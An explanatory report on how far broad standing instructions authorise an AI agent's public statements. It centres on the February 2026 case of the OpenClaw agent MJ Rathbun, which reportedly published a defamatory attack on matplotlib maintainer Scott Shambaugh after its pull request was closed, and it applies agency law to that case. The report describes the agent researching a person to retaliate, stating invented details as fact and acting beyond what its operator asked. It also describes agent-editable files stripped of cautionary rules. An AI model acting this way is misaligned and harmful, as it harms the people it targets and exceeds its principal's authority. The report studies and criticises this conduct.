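# When a broad standing instruction authorises an AI agent's public statements

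## The question, and a case from February 2026

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions, such as posting or sending messages, on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Principals often tell their agents, in a few words, to blog about their work or handle replies, and then leave them running. This is a standing instruction, which has to govern many future actions whose circumstances nobody yet knows. Weeks later the agent may publish something that nobody has reviewed, and it can be hard to tell whether the instruction covered it. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, has long dealt with the same difficulty. Its rules differ between countries, and those discussed here are mainly from United States common law, which judges have built up case by case.

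In February 2026 an agent named MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. As far as anyone can tell, no one had asked for the attack, but the agent did have instructions to blog.

### The rejected code and the post

People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month, according to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh's first account of the incident. Its maintainers had been struggling with a surge of poor contributions from AI coding tools, and had adopted a policy that any new code must be backed by a human who can show that they understand the change. The agent MJ Rathbun nonetheless opened a pull request, a proposal to alter the project's code that a maintainer can accept or close. Willison's short commentary, also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece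 on Me* (2026), pointed out that the pull request answered an issue labelled "Good first issue". It replaced one array operation with a faster equivalent in three places, and the agent measured a drop from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or 36%. Shambaugh closed the pull request, writing that the issue was for human contributors.

Rathbun (2026) listed its next steps in *Two Hours of War*. It searched Shambaugh's record on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, and found at least seven performance improvements of his own that matplotlib had accepted, one of them with a speedup of only 25%. It used these to accuse him of hypocrisy. It published a post on its website titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", then left a comment on the closed request with a link to the post and the words "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The lessons it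 recorded included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back", and it planned to document future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors. By its own account, about two hours had passed since it submitted the code.

The attack was about 1,100 words long. In part of it, the agent argued that projects should judge code on its merits, a view many human bloggers would endorse. In the rest, it claimed that Shambaugh felt threatened, was insecure and was protecting "his little fiefdom". Shambaugh says the agent also presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the web.

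MJ Rathbun later published an apology, but the attack stayed online. In *Forensics and More Fallout*, the third part of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh uses GitHub activity data to describe a continuous 59-hour stretch, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, in which the agent was active at regular intervals day and night. The attack appeared eight hours into that stretch, and the apology came before it ended. The agent then went on submitting code to other projects and blogging about it. The person running it left it on for six days after the attack.

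### What the operator had told the agent

That person came forward anonymously in mid-February. Shambaugh calls them the operator, and in agency terms they are the principal. *The Operator Came Forward*, the fourth part of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces much of their statement. They had set up the agent with OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents, on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. They switched between models from several companies. They called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific open-source software.

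The agent's main job was to "act as an autonomous scientific coder" by finding bugs, fixing them and opening pull requests. The operator also told it to create a website and "blog frequently about what it was working on", to reflect on improvements, and to document its engagement on GitHub. The operator's stated reason was convenience, since they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. So the blog was primarily a progress report for the operator, although anyone could read it.

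The operator's day-to-day messages were five to ten words long, such as "any blog updates?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment or a mention on GitHub, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it went up. One sentence of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context makes clear that "did not" was meant. When the agent reported that its comment on the matplotlib request had drawn negative feedback, the operator replied "you should act more professional" and, by their own account, said nothing more. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported that the operator gave Shambaugh a conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

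A handful of short messages could keep an agent busy for 59 hours partly because of a set of plain text files. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an introduction by Northeastern University's Bau Lab, explains that a language model retains nothing between sessions, so OpenClaw gives the agent files that describe who it is and what it has been doing. SOUL.md holds its personality and values, AGENTS.md holds its operating rules, and other files hold its memories. The agent can edit all of them. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends using the soul file for tone, opinions and bluntness and keeping operating rules in AGENTS.md, but both files go to the same model.

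The rest of the answer is scheduling. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a periodic turn in which the agent checks for anything that needs attention; Bau Lab puts the interval at about half an hour. Users can also schedule jobs for particular times with cron. According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, the software saves these jobs to disk so that they survive a restart. When a job comes due, the scheduler wakes the agent and gives it the job's text and the standing files. The model answers with commands (read the new mentions, reply to one, publish a page) and the software carries them out. MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to create reminders of this kind "for almost everything" and to manage them itself. The agent could therefore keep making public statements from an instruction typed once, with nobody at the keyboard.

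MJ Rathbun's soul file was mostly about the agent's manner. It opened with the statement that the agent was a "scientific programming God". The table shows the lines relevant to public speech beside those in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the text a new agent starts with.

| Subject | OpenClaw's default | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | "Have opinions." | "Have strong opinions." "Commit to a take." |
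| Opposition | No line | "Don't stand down." "Push back when necessary." |
| Criticism | No line | "Call things out." "Charm over cruelty, but no sugarcoating." |
| Free speech | No line | "Champion Free Speech." |
| Public actions | "Be careful with external actions (emails, tweets, anything public)." | No line |
| Doubt | "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." | No line |
| Whose voice | "You're not the user's voice — be careful in group chats." | No line |
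| Limits | "Private things stay private. Period." | "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." |

The default file already contained the cautious lines at about the time of the incident. They appear in a copy in skills421's *An interview with the creator of OpenClaw* (2026), a blog post from that February. MJ Rathbun's file probably began as the default, because it ends with the same passage on memory, almost word for word. If so, either the operator or the agent removed the cautious lines. OpenClaw's personality guide offers a ready-made prompt that would make similar changes. It tells the agent to rewrite its own soul file and "Delete every rule that sounds corporate," and it supplies several lines that nearly match MJ Rathbun's. Whether the operator used this prompt is unknown.

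### How far the agent acted alone

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent researched, wrote and published the attack with no human instructing, reviewing or approving it. He gives several reasons. Two researched posts of about a thousand words each came out faster than a person could have written them. The agent's posts show the usual signs of machine writing, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes, a wandering argument and a different kind of apostrophe. A troll would be unlikely to apologise and then attack nobody else, and there was little reason to expect the post to go viral.

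Within that 75%, he leaves open who wrote the soul file. The misspelling in "Your a scientific programming God!" looks like a human error. Other lines read like a model's work, and the operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" entered the file. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator supplied several lines and the agent added and revised others. Who wrote each line matters for deciding what the agent was authorised to do, as well as who is to blame, because a line the agent wrote for itself is poor evidence of what its principal wanted.

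Shambaugh puts a 20% probability on the operator having directed the attack, or having watched it happen and approved. The operator could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours, took six days to come forward, and may have invented the whole statement, including the soul file. Someone also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story going viral, which could point to a financial motive, though Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists. He gives the remaining 5% to a human posing as an AI. No agent was known to have done such a thing before, and an early study from Tsinghua University had estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

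These estimates come from one man, who was also the target. Others were less sure. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but added that telling one to do it would be easy. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*, the information available online gave no way of knowing. The 59 hours are good evidence that software was running, but weaker evidence that nobody was directing it, since a single sentence from the operator in the seventh hour would have left the same trace on GitHub. The operator's account cannot settle the matter, because it is anonymous and no outsider can check it. The public record of what the agent did is limited to GitHub. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator has since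 deleted the agent's virtual machine. Any logs on it will be gone too unless the operator kept a copy. *No One to Blame* (2026), which tests a framework of AI unaccountability on OpenClaw, works within the same limits. It uses Shambaugh's report as one of its three public sources and marks a condition "not detected" rather than absent when it finds no sign of it.

Shambaugh thinks the exact degree of autonomy matters little, since personalised harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. That seems right for someone in his position, but the degree of autonomy matters a great deal to the question of authority. If the operator ordered the post, the operator plainly wanted it, and if a human wrote it by hand, there was no agent. The answer depends on what a few broad instructions meant only in the version Shambaugh finds most likely. The case is worth studying on that version,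 even though he estimates a one in four chance that it is false.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

On that version, nobody ordered the post or explicitly forbade it. "Don't be an asshole" can certainly be read as ruling out a thousand words on a stranger's insecurities, but the same file also contained "Don't stand down" and "Everything else is fair game", and the agent had to interpret them together. The operator had, however, undoubtedly invited the agent to speak in public, often, in its own words and without checking first.

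In this report, a public statement is anything an agent communicates to people other than its principal, from a forum reply to a press release. Both the one-line comment on the closed pull request and the long post it led to are public statements. A third party is anyone other than the principal and the agent who reads such a statement, relies on it or is harmed by it. Shambaugh was a third party, and so were the people who commented on the controversy. The Decoder reports that roughly a quarter of those commenters took the agent's side.

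Much of the argument about the case has been over whether the operator was "responsible". In a comment that The Shamblog quotes and describes as confused, the agent itself argued that a boss who corrects an employee only after the event bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand, which is close to the reverse of what most people would think. But "responsible" can mean that the agent was allowed to do this, that the operator must answer for it, or that somebody ought to have checked, and one of these can be true while another is false.

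Whether the agent may say this is a matter between the agent and its principal, and it depends on actual authority. An agent has actual authority when, at the time it acts, it reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants the act done. An instruction to blog about bug fixes surely covers a post about a bug fix, and it may cover a complaint about a project's policy on AI contributions. It is much more doubtful that it covers comments on the character of the maintainer who applied the policy. The operator's purpose was to have something to read in place of messages, which does little to support such a broad reading.

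Whether the principal must answer for the statement also depends on the principal's dealings with the outside world. A principal can be bound by a statement that the agent was not authorised to make. Apparent authority is the power to bind a principal that arises when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent is authorised. Ratification is a principal's later acceptance of an unauthorised act, which gives it the effect of an authorised one. The six days the operator left the agent running and the mild advice to be more professional don't affect what the agent could reasonably have believed when it published, but they may help show whether the operator accepted the post afterwards.

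Whether an agent should ask first is a question of good conduct under uncertainty, which having authority does not settle. An agent with fair grounds for thinking that its principal would approve of a post may still do well to check if the post names someone and would be hard to take back. An agent that lacks authority and knows its principal would refuse should leave the post unpublished without asking. OpenClaw's default instructions in February were to ask when in doubt. By November 2026, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* had a different rule: "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for." An agent with orders to blog frequently could take that rule to exempt every post it writes, including the one about Shambaugh, unless it first works out how much its principal had asked for.

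## Whether the law of agency applies to software

Agency law has rules for deciding how much a principal has authorised, but judges developed them for people, and MJ Rathbun was software. A lawyer could fairly argue that, in law, it had no principal who could have authorised the attack on Shambaugh.

### What the Restatement requires of an agent

American courts often take their agency law from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law that binds a court only as far as the court adopts it. Under section 1.01, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when the principal shows assent that another person will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, and that person agrees or "otherwise consents so to act". The relationship is fiduciary, which means that the agent must put the principal's interests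 first in whatever the agency covers. Section 8.01 imposes a duty of loyalty, and section 8.09 a duty to act only within actual authority and to follow the principal's lawful instructions.

MJ Rathbun's operator did what a principal does, by telling the software to blog and keeping the power to stop it. The obstacle to applying agency law is that the software has no legal position of its own. A model can answer "will do" or refuse a request, but neither reply changes what it owes in law. It owes no duty that a court could enforce, so if the attack had cost the operator money, the operator could not have recovered it from the software.

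In comment e to section 1.04, the Restatement's drafters wrote that software "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" (quoted in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a 2020 law student note by Powell). The comment classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", much as it classes animals and inanimate objects. In their note on sources, the drafters rely on an article by Joseph Sommer, who argued that a programmed machine cannot be an agent because it owes no duties, has no will beyond its programming, cannot sue or be sued, and has no interests of its own.

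Powell builds on the comment's qualification "at present". He argues that the drafters had in mind programs that carry out fixed steps, whereas autonomous systems can plan and cope with events that nobody anticipated. An OpenClaw agent fits the second description well enough. But better planning answers only Sommer's point about will, and the agent still owes no duties and cannot be sued.

Powell's main proposal is therefore that the law should recognise autonomous systems as persons. His fallback is a limited liability company with no human members, which the software would control. The company would be a legal person and could serve as the agent. He concedes that state legislatures could prevent this by amending their company statutes.

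### Software as a tool

If a program cannot be an agent, the simplest course is to treat whatever it does as the act of the person using it. The question of the program's authority then does not arise, just as it does not arise for a printing press used to print a libel. The main advantage of this view is that no one can avoid responsibility by blaming the program. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, warn that talking about software as a person could lead to legal personhood for it, which would shield the people who deploy it from liability. Air Canada sought a similar shield when it suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected the argument.

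In August 2026 a federal appeals court treated an AI assistant as a tool. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose assistant shops on Amazon's website for its users, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal statute against unauthorised access to computers. The Ninth Circuit lifted a lower court's order that Perplexity keep the assistant off the site while the case went on. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the central finding that, however advanced the assistant may be, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the facts before it, the court found that the users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. In September the court rejected Amazon's further attempt to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

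The ruling is narrower than that phrase suggests. The judges noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what AI agents do. They confined their holding to the meaning of "access" and left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort, the branch of law that covers defamation. They also reasoned that Amazon's theory could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution. That reason applies only to criminal statutes, which courts read in the defendant's favour when the wording is doubtful.

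The users in that case were also much closer to the machine's acts than MJ Rathbun's operator was to the post. A shopper asks for a purchase and the assistant sets about making it. *When the machine gets you in trouble*, on the legal blog internetcases, traces the court's reasoning to Netcom, a 1995 copyright case in which a network operator was not directly liable for copies that its computers made automatically when a user posted something. Both courts looked for a link between a person's deliberate act and the particular thing the machine did. The blog suggests several factors that affect the strength of that link, including how specifically the person defined the objective and how far the outcome follows from ordinary, foreseeable use. "Blog frequently" is a very unspecific objective. It is at least arguable that an attack on a maintainer is a foreseeable result of it, given a soul file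 that includes "Don't stand down".

A more basic limitation of the tool view is that it leaves no room for an out-of-authority statement, meaning a public statement that the agent had no actual authority to make. A tool cannot exceed its instructions, so on a strict version of the view, a post about a bug fix and a thousand-word post about Shambaugh's insecurities are equally the operator's own acts. That may be the right result for the person harmed, but it cannot help an agent decide what to publish.

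### What statutes already settle

American legislatures dealt with part of the problem long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute of 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action, or respond to one, without an individual reviewing it. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or read the terms, and an electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual. The official commentary describes the electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, so the statute's use of the word "agent" does not make the law of agency apply. Like the Restatement, the commentary leaves room for change, and it says that courts may adapt the definition if programs come to act autonomously.

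The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but it applies only if the electronic agent's action is legally attributable to the person whom the contract would bind. The Act leaves other law to determine when an action is attributable.

Both statutes concern transactions. If an operator's agent had agreed to buy web hosting for the blog, they would prevent the operator from escaping the contract merely because no human had seen the order. They have little bearing on an essay about a volunteer's character, which is neither an offer nor an acceptance. The fact that software can bind its user to a purchase without review does not imply that it can make the user the author of anything else it publishes.

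California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is broader because it covers harm of any kind. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Shambaugh sued under California law, the operator therefore could not defend the claim by saying that MJ Rathbun had acted by itself. The statute preserves other arguments, so the operator could still contest causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to the fault of others. Shambaugh would also still have to prove every element of his claim. The bar on the autonomy defence applies whether or not the operator authorised the post.

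Although software cannot itself be a legal agent, the company behind it can. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, argue that a customer of an AI shopping service might persuade a court that the provider was acting as the customer's agent and therefore owed the customer fiduciary duties. In 2024, a federal court in California allowed a similar claim to proceed in Mobley v. Workday, on the theory that a company selling AI screening of job applicants had acted as the employers' agent (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). This argument would probably not help in the matplotlib case, because although companies supplied the models, no service provider stood between the operator and the blog.

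### Borrowing the rules by analogy

Scholars who want to apply agency law to AI agents disagree about how much of it to use. Samir Chopra and Laurence White went furthest in their 2011 book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. They argued for treating sufficiently capable programs as the legal agents of their users, mainly to protect both users and the people they deal with. If programs are treated strictly as tools, the user is responsible for every malfunction. Under agency law, the user's responsibility would depend on what authority the program had, or appeared to have. A user would therefore not be bound by a wildly aberrant contract, but would be bound by one that the other party had reason to trust. Chopra and White also expected the law eventually to accept programs as persons as the programs grew more independent.

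Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can attribute an AI system's conduct to humans without granting the system personhood. Courts, they say, infer, impute and sometimes invent intent to allocate blame and manage risk, as they do with corporations, and the law has never used intent simply to describe a state of mind. On this view, AI systems can be "non-personal agents", and existing doctrines, including agency and employers' liability for their employees, can attribute their conduct to identifiable humans. Where the argument relies on agency law, it still has to overcome comment e.

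In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) mostly uses agency law to identify problems. He imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from an investment of $100,000. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform, whether limits the user never mentioned apply, and whether and how often it must report back or ask for consent. Lawyers have asked such questions about human agents for centuries, under headings like discretionary authority and loyalty. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work as well for AI agents. Incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail against software that acts very fast, on a huge scale and for reasons no one can interpret.

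Agency law and computer science match most closely in how they treat incomplete instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who asks for a document to be sent by overnight mail but names no courier. A human agent may choose one, because the law implies the authority reasonably needed for the task. Computer scientists call the same problem an incomplete objective. No one can write down every constraint in advance, so the system has to behave acceptably in situations the instructions don't cover. They usually address this by training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai find that this training neglects two things agency law requires: loyalty to the particular principal and disclosure to third parties of whom the agent is acting for. Both issues arose in February, when MJ Rathbun wrote under its own name for an anonymous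 operator and Shambaugh had no way of knowing whom to complain to.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues most directly against the analogy between AI agents and legal agents. It presents agency law as a set of restraints on people's tendency to look after themselves. People stay loyal to a principal partly because they care about their reputation, future income, assets and freedom. A model has none of these to lose, so the threat of liability cannot discipline it directly. Programming a model to behave dutifully does not give it a legal duty, and a consumer who thinks otherwise may trust it far too much.

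The paper's other objection is that an AI agent serves too many parties to give the user undivided loyalty. The company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who builds a product around it and the user all shape what it does, and the developer's instructions usually override the user's. MJ Rathbun is a fair example. It used models from several companies, OpenClaw's default files and a soul file that it could rewrite.

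The point about discipline seems correct, and the analogy's defenders largely accept it. Riedl and Desai observe that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties and that software cannot. That is a reason not to rely on the law's sanctions, but it doesn't change what the duties require. "Publish only what your principal has authorised" is a sensible rule even for an agent that a lawsuit can't deter, provided there is some other way to make it comply. Desai and Riedl propose engineering, which they think can constrain software more tightly than the law constrains a human agent. A person who holds the office keys can misuse them and face the consequences later, whereas software without the credentials to post cannot post.

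Divided control is the harder problem, because applying a standard based on the principal's wishes requires knowing who the principal is. But human agents don't owe undivided obedience either. Under section 8.09, their duty to obey covers only lawful instructions, and a lawyer or broker also answers to a regulator. A model developer's ban on harassment can work in a similar way, by setting limits within which the agent follows the user's wishes. Divided control becomes a real conflict of loyalty when the developer steers the agent towards the developer's own profit, as in Riedl and Desai's example of a shopping agent that passes over the cheapest offer because its maker has a deal with another seller.

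### A rule for courts and a standard for conduct

Desai and Riedl propose treating agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and applying it to software "only by analogy". They explain this limit with a distinction they credit to Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement (Third). In computer science an agent is an instrument that adds to what its user can do, while in law an agent extends the principal's legal personality.

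The common law is a better source for such a specification than some other legal systems, because its test of actual authority depends on the principal's wishes as they appear to the agent. In civil-law systems, authority can exist without the agent's knowledge. Under section 167 of the German Civil Code, for example, a principal may grant authority by a declaration to the third party alone. Applied to software, this rule would avoid the question of what a program understands, but German law also expects the agent to be a person, and a grant that the agent doesn't know about cannot guide what the agent does.

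A common-law court would ask what the agent believed and whether the belief was reasonable. A developer can instead ask what a careful reader with the same instructions, files and message history would take the principal to want, which has an answer whether or not the software believes anything. That answer can differ from what the software is technically able to do. MJ Rathbun had permission to publish on its own website, and that permission was the same for a bug report and for the attack. Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can establish that a system gave an agent permission to act, but not under what legal authority it acted. They propose a registry that ties each agent to a responsible legal person, and machine-readable legal terms that software checks before each act.

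Courts apply agency law after the event to decide whether one person is bound by, or must pay for, what another did. For this purpose, both the principal and the agent must be legal persons, so under current law software cannot be the agent. Agency law can also serve as a standard of conduct, which an AI agent can use to decide what to publish and the people who build and check it can use to assess its posts. Under that standard, an AI agent can have or lack authority for a post without being a legal agent. The two uses can give different answers about the same post. For example, an operator might escape liability because the injured person cannot prove fault, even though the agent should never have made the statement.

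## What a broad instruction authorises

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, a broad instruction authorises an agent to take any action that it reasonably believes, at the time, its principal wants. The section applies only to acts with legal consequences for the principal, which most blog posts don't have, but the same test works as a standard of conduct for any post. Section 2.02 sets out what makes the agent's belief reasonable. An agent that publishes something based on an unreasonable reading of its instruction breaches its duty under section 8.09 to stay within its authority, even if the post harms nobody.

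### Reading the words

The agent has to start from a manifestation, meaning words or conduct that convey the principal's wishes to it. A wish the principal keeps private neither gives nor removes authority. MJ Rathbun's operator later explained that the blog was meant to save them from reading messages, but their statement doesn't show that they told the agent this. They also wrote that they had framed the project "internally" as a social experiment, so the agent may not have known that either. It did receive questions such as "what code did you fix?" and "any blog updates?", from which a careful reader could have inferred that the operator wanted the blog as a record of work.

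If the agent knows that its principal uses a word in an unusual way, the principal's meaning prevails. Suppose an operator always writes "post it" to mean that the agent should save a draft for them to look at. An agent that has learned this has authority to save a draft, and it can't defend publishing by citing the normal meaning of "post". The rule can also widen authority. If the agent knows that its operator calls all programming work "bug fixes", the instruction to blog about bug fixes covers a post about a new feature.

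If the agent does not know what the principal meant by the instruction, it must read it as a reasonable person in its position would, taking account of the context, any circumstances it has notice of, and its fiduciary duty. The duty stops an agent from choosing whichever reading suits it. A human agent paid per post, for example, could not treat "blog frequently" as an order to publish forty times a day. An AI agent earns no fee, but it may still lean towards a reading for reasons unrelated to the principal, for instance because it has just been processing a quarrel.

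An agent's authority also covers acts the principal did not mention, if they are "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text for law students, gives the example of an auctioneer who may accept bids for hand-painted figurines because the client wants to sell them. Lawyers call this implied authority. It is a form of actual authority, as is express authority, which covers what the principal said to do.

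A comment to section 2.02, quoted in an American Law Institute note on a 2018 case, adds that an agent may normally assume that the principal wants it to "proceed in the usual and ordinary way". For a coding agent with a blog, choosing a title and linking to the pull request are surely incidental. It is harder to say what else is usual, because agents that blog about their work are too new to have customs. Human programmers do complain on their blogs about rejected patches, so judging an agent by their customs would allow it to be fairly outspoken.

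### When the words run out

Even a clear order leaves some questions open. DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, imagines the owner of a menagerie who tells an agent, "Buy no more horses." Whether the agent may buy a zebra depends on why the owner gave the order. If the stable is full, buying a zebra would follow the owner's words but not serve the owner's purpose. If the owner thinks visitors are bored with horses, a zebra may be welcome.

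In another of DeMott's examples, the agent has $100,000 to spend "as you see fit". If it buys llamas rather than goats, the owner has no ground for complaint. But the agent's discretion is limited to running the existing menagerie and does not extend to changing the nature of the business. Buying cobras might do that, since venomous snakes need different keepers and insurance, and may frighten off visiting families. The purchase could therefore exceed the agent's authority even though the owner never mentioned snakes.

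The Restatement explains in another comment to section 2.02 that an act's serious consequences for the principal can cast doubt on the agent's authority to do it, even when the instruction leaves the agent room to choose. The more serious the legal consequences of an incidental act, the less safely an agent can assume that a general instruction included it.

Two nursing home cases show how this works. In a 2012 Kentucky case, which Justia's *Ping v. Beverly Enters., Inc* summarises, a daughter signed her mother's admission papers along with an optional agreement to send any future dispute to arbitration, giving up the right to sue in court. After her mother died, she sued the home for negligence. The state's supreme court held that she had no authority to sign the arbitration agreement, so the home could not enforce it. Lexplug's *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska* records that a Nebraska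 court reached the same result, because authority to sign the papers necessary for admission did not include authority to waive access to the courts. Arbitration was not a condition of admission, so the agent could have arranged the admission without agreeing to it.

In Dye v. Tamko, a 2018 case in the American Law Institute's note, some homeowners hired roofers to buy and install shingles. The manufacturer had printed its terms, including an arbitration clause, on the packaging. The Eleventh Circuit held that the roofers had bound the homeowners by opening the packages, since accepting the terms was incidental to buying the shingles and reasonably necessary for it. The homeowners lost much the same right as the nursing-home residents would have lost, but here the loss came with a purchase they had authorised.

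Not every court has drawn the line there. In Barron, a 2011 New Mexico case, a resident had told the home that her agent would handle all the admission paperwork, without setting any limit. The court held that this covered the decision to arbitrate. So the seriousness of an act counts against authority, but a sufficiently broad grant can outweigh it. An AI agent deciding what to publish can likewise consider whether its job requires the statement and how much the statement could harm its principal.

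### Authority to speak for someone

Someone who does a job for another person doesn't always have authority to speak for them. The United States Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Lindke v. Freed*. James Freed, the city manager of Port Huron, Michigan, posted on Facebook about both his family and his work. When a resident, Kevin Lindke, left unwelcome comments, Freed deleted them and blocked him. Lindke sued for violation of his right to free speech, which only the government can violate, so the case depended on whether Freed had been acting for the government. Justice Barrett (2024) wrote for a unanimous court that an official's posts count as the state's only if the official had actual authority to speak for it and purported to use that authority.

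Freed's job did not settle the matter. The Congressional Research Service's *Lindke v. Freed and Government Officials' Use of Social Media* explains that public employees keep some freedom to speak privately even when they share information about their work. Barrett also warned courts against relying on "excessively broad job descriptions", in a passage quoted in Eric Goldman's blog post *Supreme Court Addresses When Government Employees' Social Media Accounts are State Action*. A court must find that making announcements is "actually part of the job", not just that it could fit within the job description. The authority must also cover the kind of speech that caused the complaint. In one of the court's examples, repeated by JD Supra, a city manager's posts about public health are not the state's if public health is not part of his portfolio.

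However, according to a passage from the same opinion quoted by FIRE, a free-speech organisation, authority over a subject "may reasonably encompass authority to speak about it officially". A director of transportation, for example, presumably needs no separate permission to announce that a bridge has closed.

Lindke is a constitutional case and requires authority to come from written law or long-standing custom, whereas a text message can be enough under agency law. Its reasoning still applies here. An operator who tells an agent to fix bugs has put it in charge of a subject, which may well include explaining the fixes to people who ask. MJ Rathbun's operator went further and asked for public writing, so the agent plainly had authority to make some statements, though it is unclear which kinds. It is also doubtful that the agent had full authority to speak for the operator. "Blog frequently"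 lets an agent publish under its own name, but not announce what its operator thinks about AI contributors, because the operator had never told it.

The law of evidence draws a similar distinction. Courts usually exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove the truth of what it asserts, but there is an exception for a party's own statements when the other side offers them. Rule 801(d)(2) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2013) extends this exception to statements by certain people connected with the party. Paragraph (C) covers a statement by someone whom the party "authorized to make a statement on the subject". Paragraph (D) covers a statement that an agent or employee of the party made during the relationship, about something that fell within its scope.

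The two paragraphs give different results when a company's truck hits a car and the driver says that he should not have been drinking. *Agent Admissions* uses this case to explain why many older courts would have excluded the remark. The company had hired him to drive and had given him no "speaking authority", least of all to admit fault. Paragraph (D) allows the remark as evidence because driving was his job and he was talking about his driving. That does not mean the company authorised the remark. Likewise, a court could admit one of MJ Rathbun's posts as evidence against its operator without deciding whether the operator wanted it. The court might not admit the post at all, since the rule defines a statement as a *person's* assertion. Under the same rule, a statement cannot by itself establish the speaker's authority to make it, which is a sensible precaution with an agent that can write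 its own account of its instructions.

What an instruction authorises can depend on how someone describes the job. In *United States v. Bonds* (2010), prosecutors wanted to prove that the baseball player Barry Bonds had lied to a grand jury about steroids. They had laboratory tests of blood and urine samples, and a witness who would testify that Bonds's trainer, Greg Anderson, had identified the samples as Bonds's when he delivered them. The trial judge excluded this testimony, and the Ninth Circuit agreed. Judge Bea dissented, and much of his dissent is about what Anderson's job was. The trial judge had treated Anderson as a trainer and a courier. Bea described Anderson's task as getting Bonds tested and reporting accurate results to him. Bea reasoned that this task required Anderson to identify the samples, and so gave him implied authority to do so.

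MJ Rathbun's operator told it to fix bugs, which gave it little reason to talk about anyone's motives. Someone defending the agent could make the same argument here, that its job was to win acceptance for AI contributors in open-source software. Nearly everything it published would then be relevant, but that job appears only in the agent's own posts.

### Four statements under the matplotlib instructions

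MJ Rathbun's instructions, in short, were to fix bugs, open pull requests, respond to issues, blog frequently about its work and document its engagement on GitHub. To give the case for authority its best chance, we can assume that the operator also wrote or accepted every line of the soul file.

Those instructions clearly authorise a post describing the matplotlib fix. The post could explain, as Rathbun did in one part of *Two Hours of War*, that the old operation interleaves elements in memory, which is slow, while the replacement copies them in contiguous blocks. It could also report the speedup and the three places where the change was safe. But the instructions do not authorise exaggeration. The speedup was in one array operation, so a claim that matplotlib would now draw charts 36% faster would have been false.

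Nobody at matplotlib asked MJ Rathbun a technical question before closing its pull request. If a reviewer had asked whether the replacement was safe for arrays of different dimensions, the agent would have had authority to reply that it was not, and to explain that it had therefore changed only places where the dimensions match. The instruction to "respond to issues" nearly covers such a reply explicitly. In any case, authority to open pull requests includes authority to answer reviewers, since maintainers can hardly accept code whose author won't discuss it.

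The limits of this authority depend on what the reviewer asks. If the reviewer had asked whether a human understood the change, as matplotlib's policy required, "yes, my operator has checked this" would have been untrue and would have committed the operator to something they had never agreed to. The same goes for a promise that the operator would maintain the code for the next two years. Both would be out-of-authority statements, even as short, polite replies in a technical discussion.

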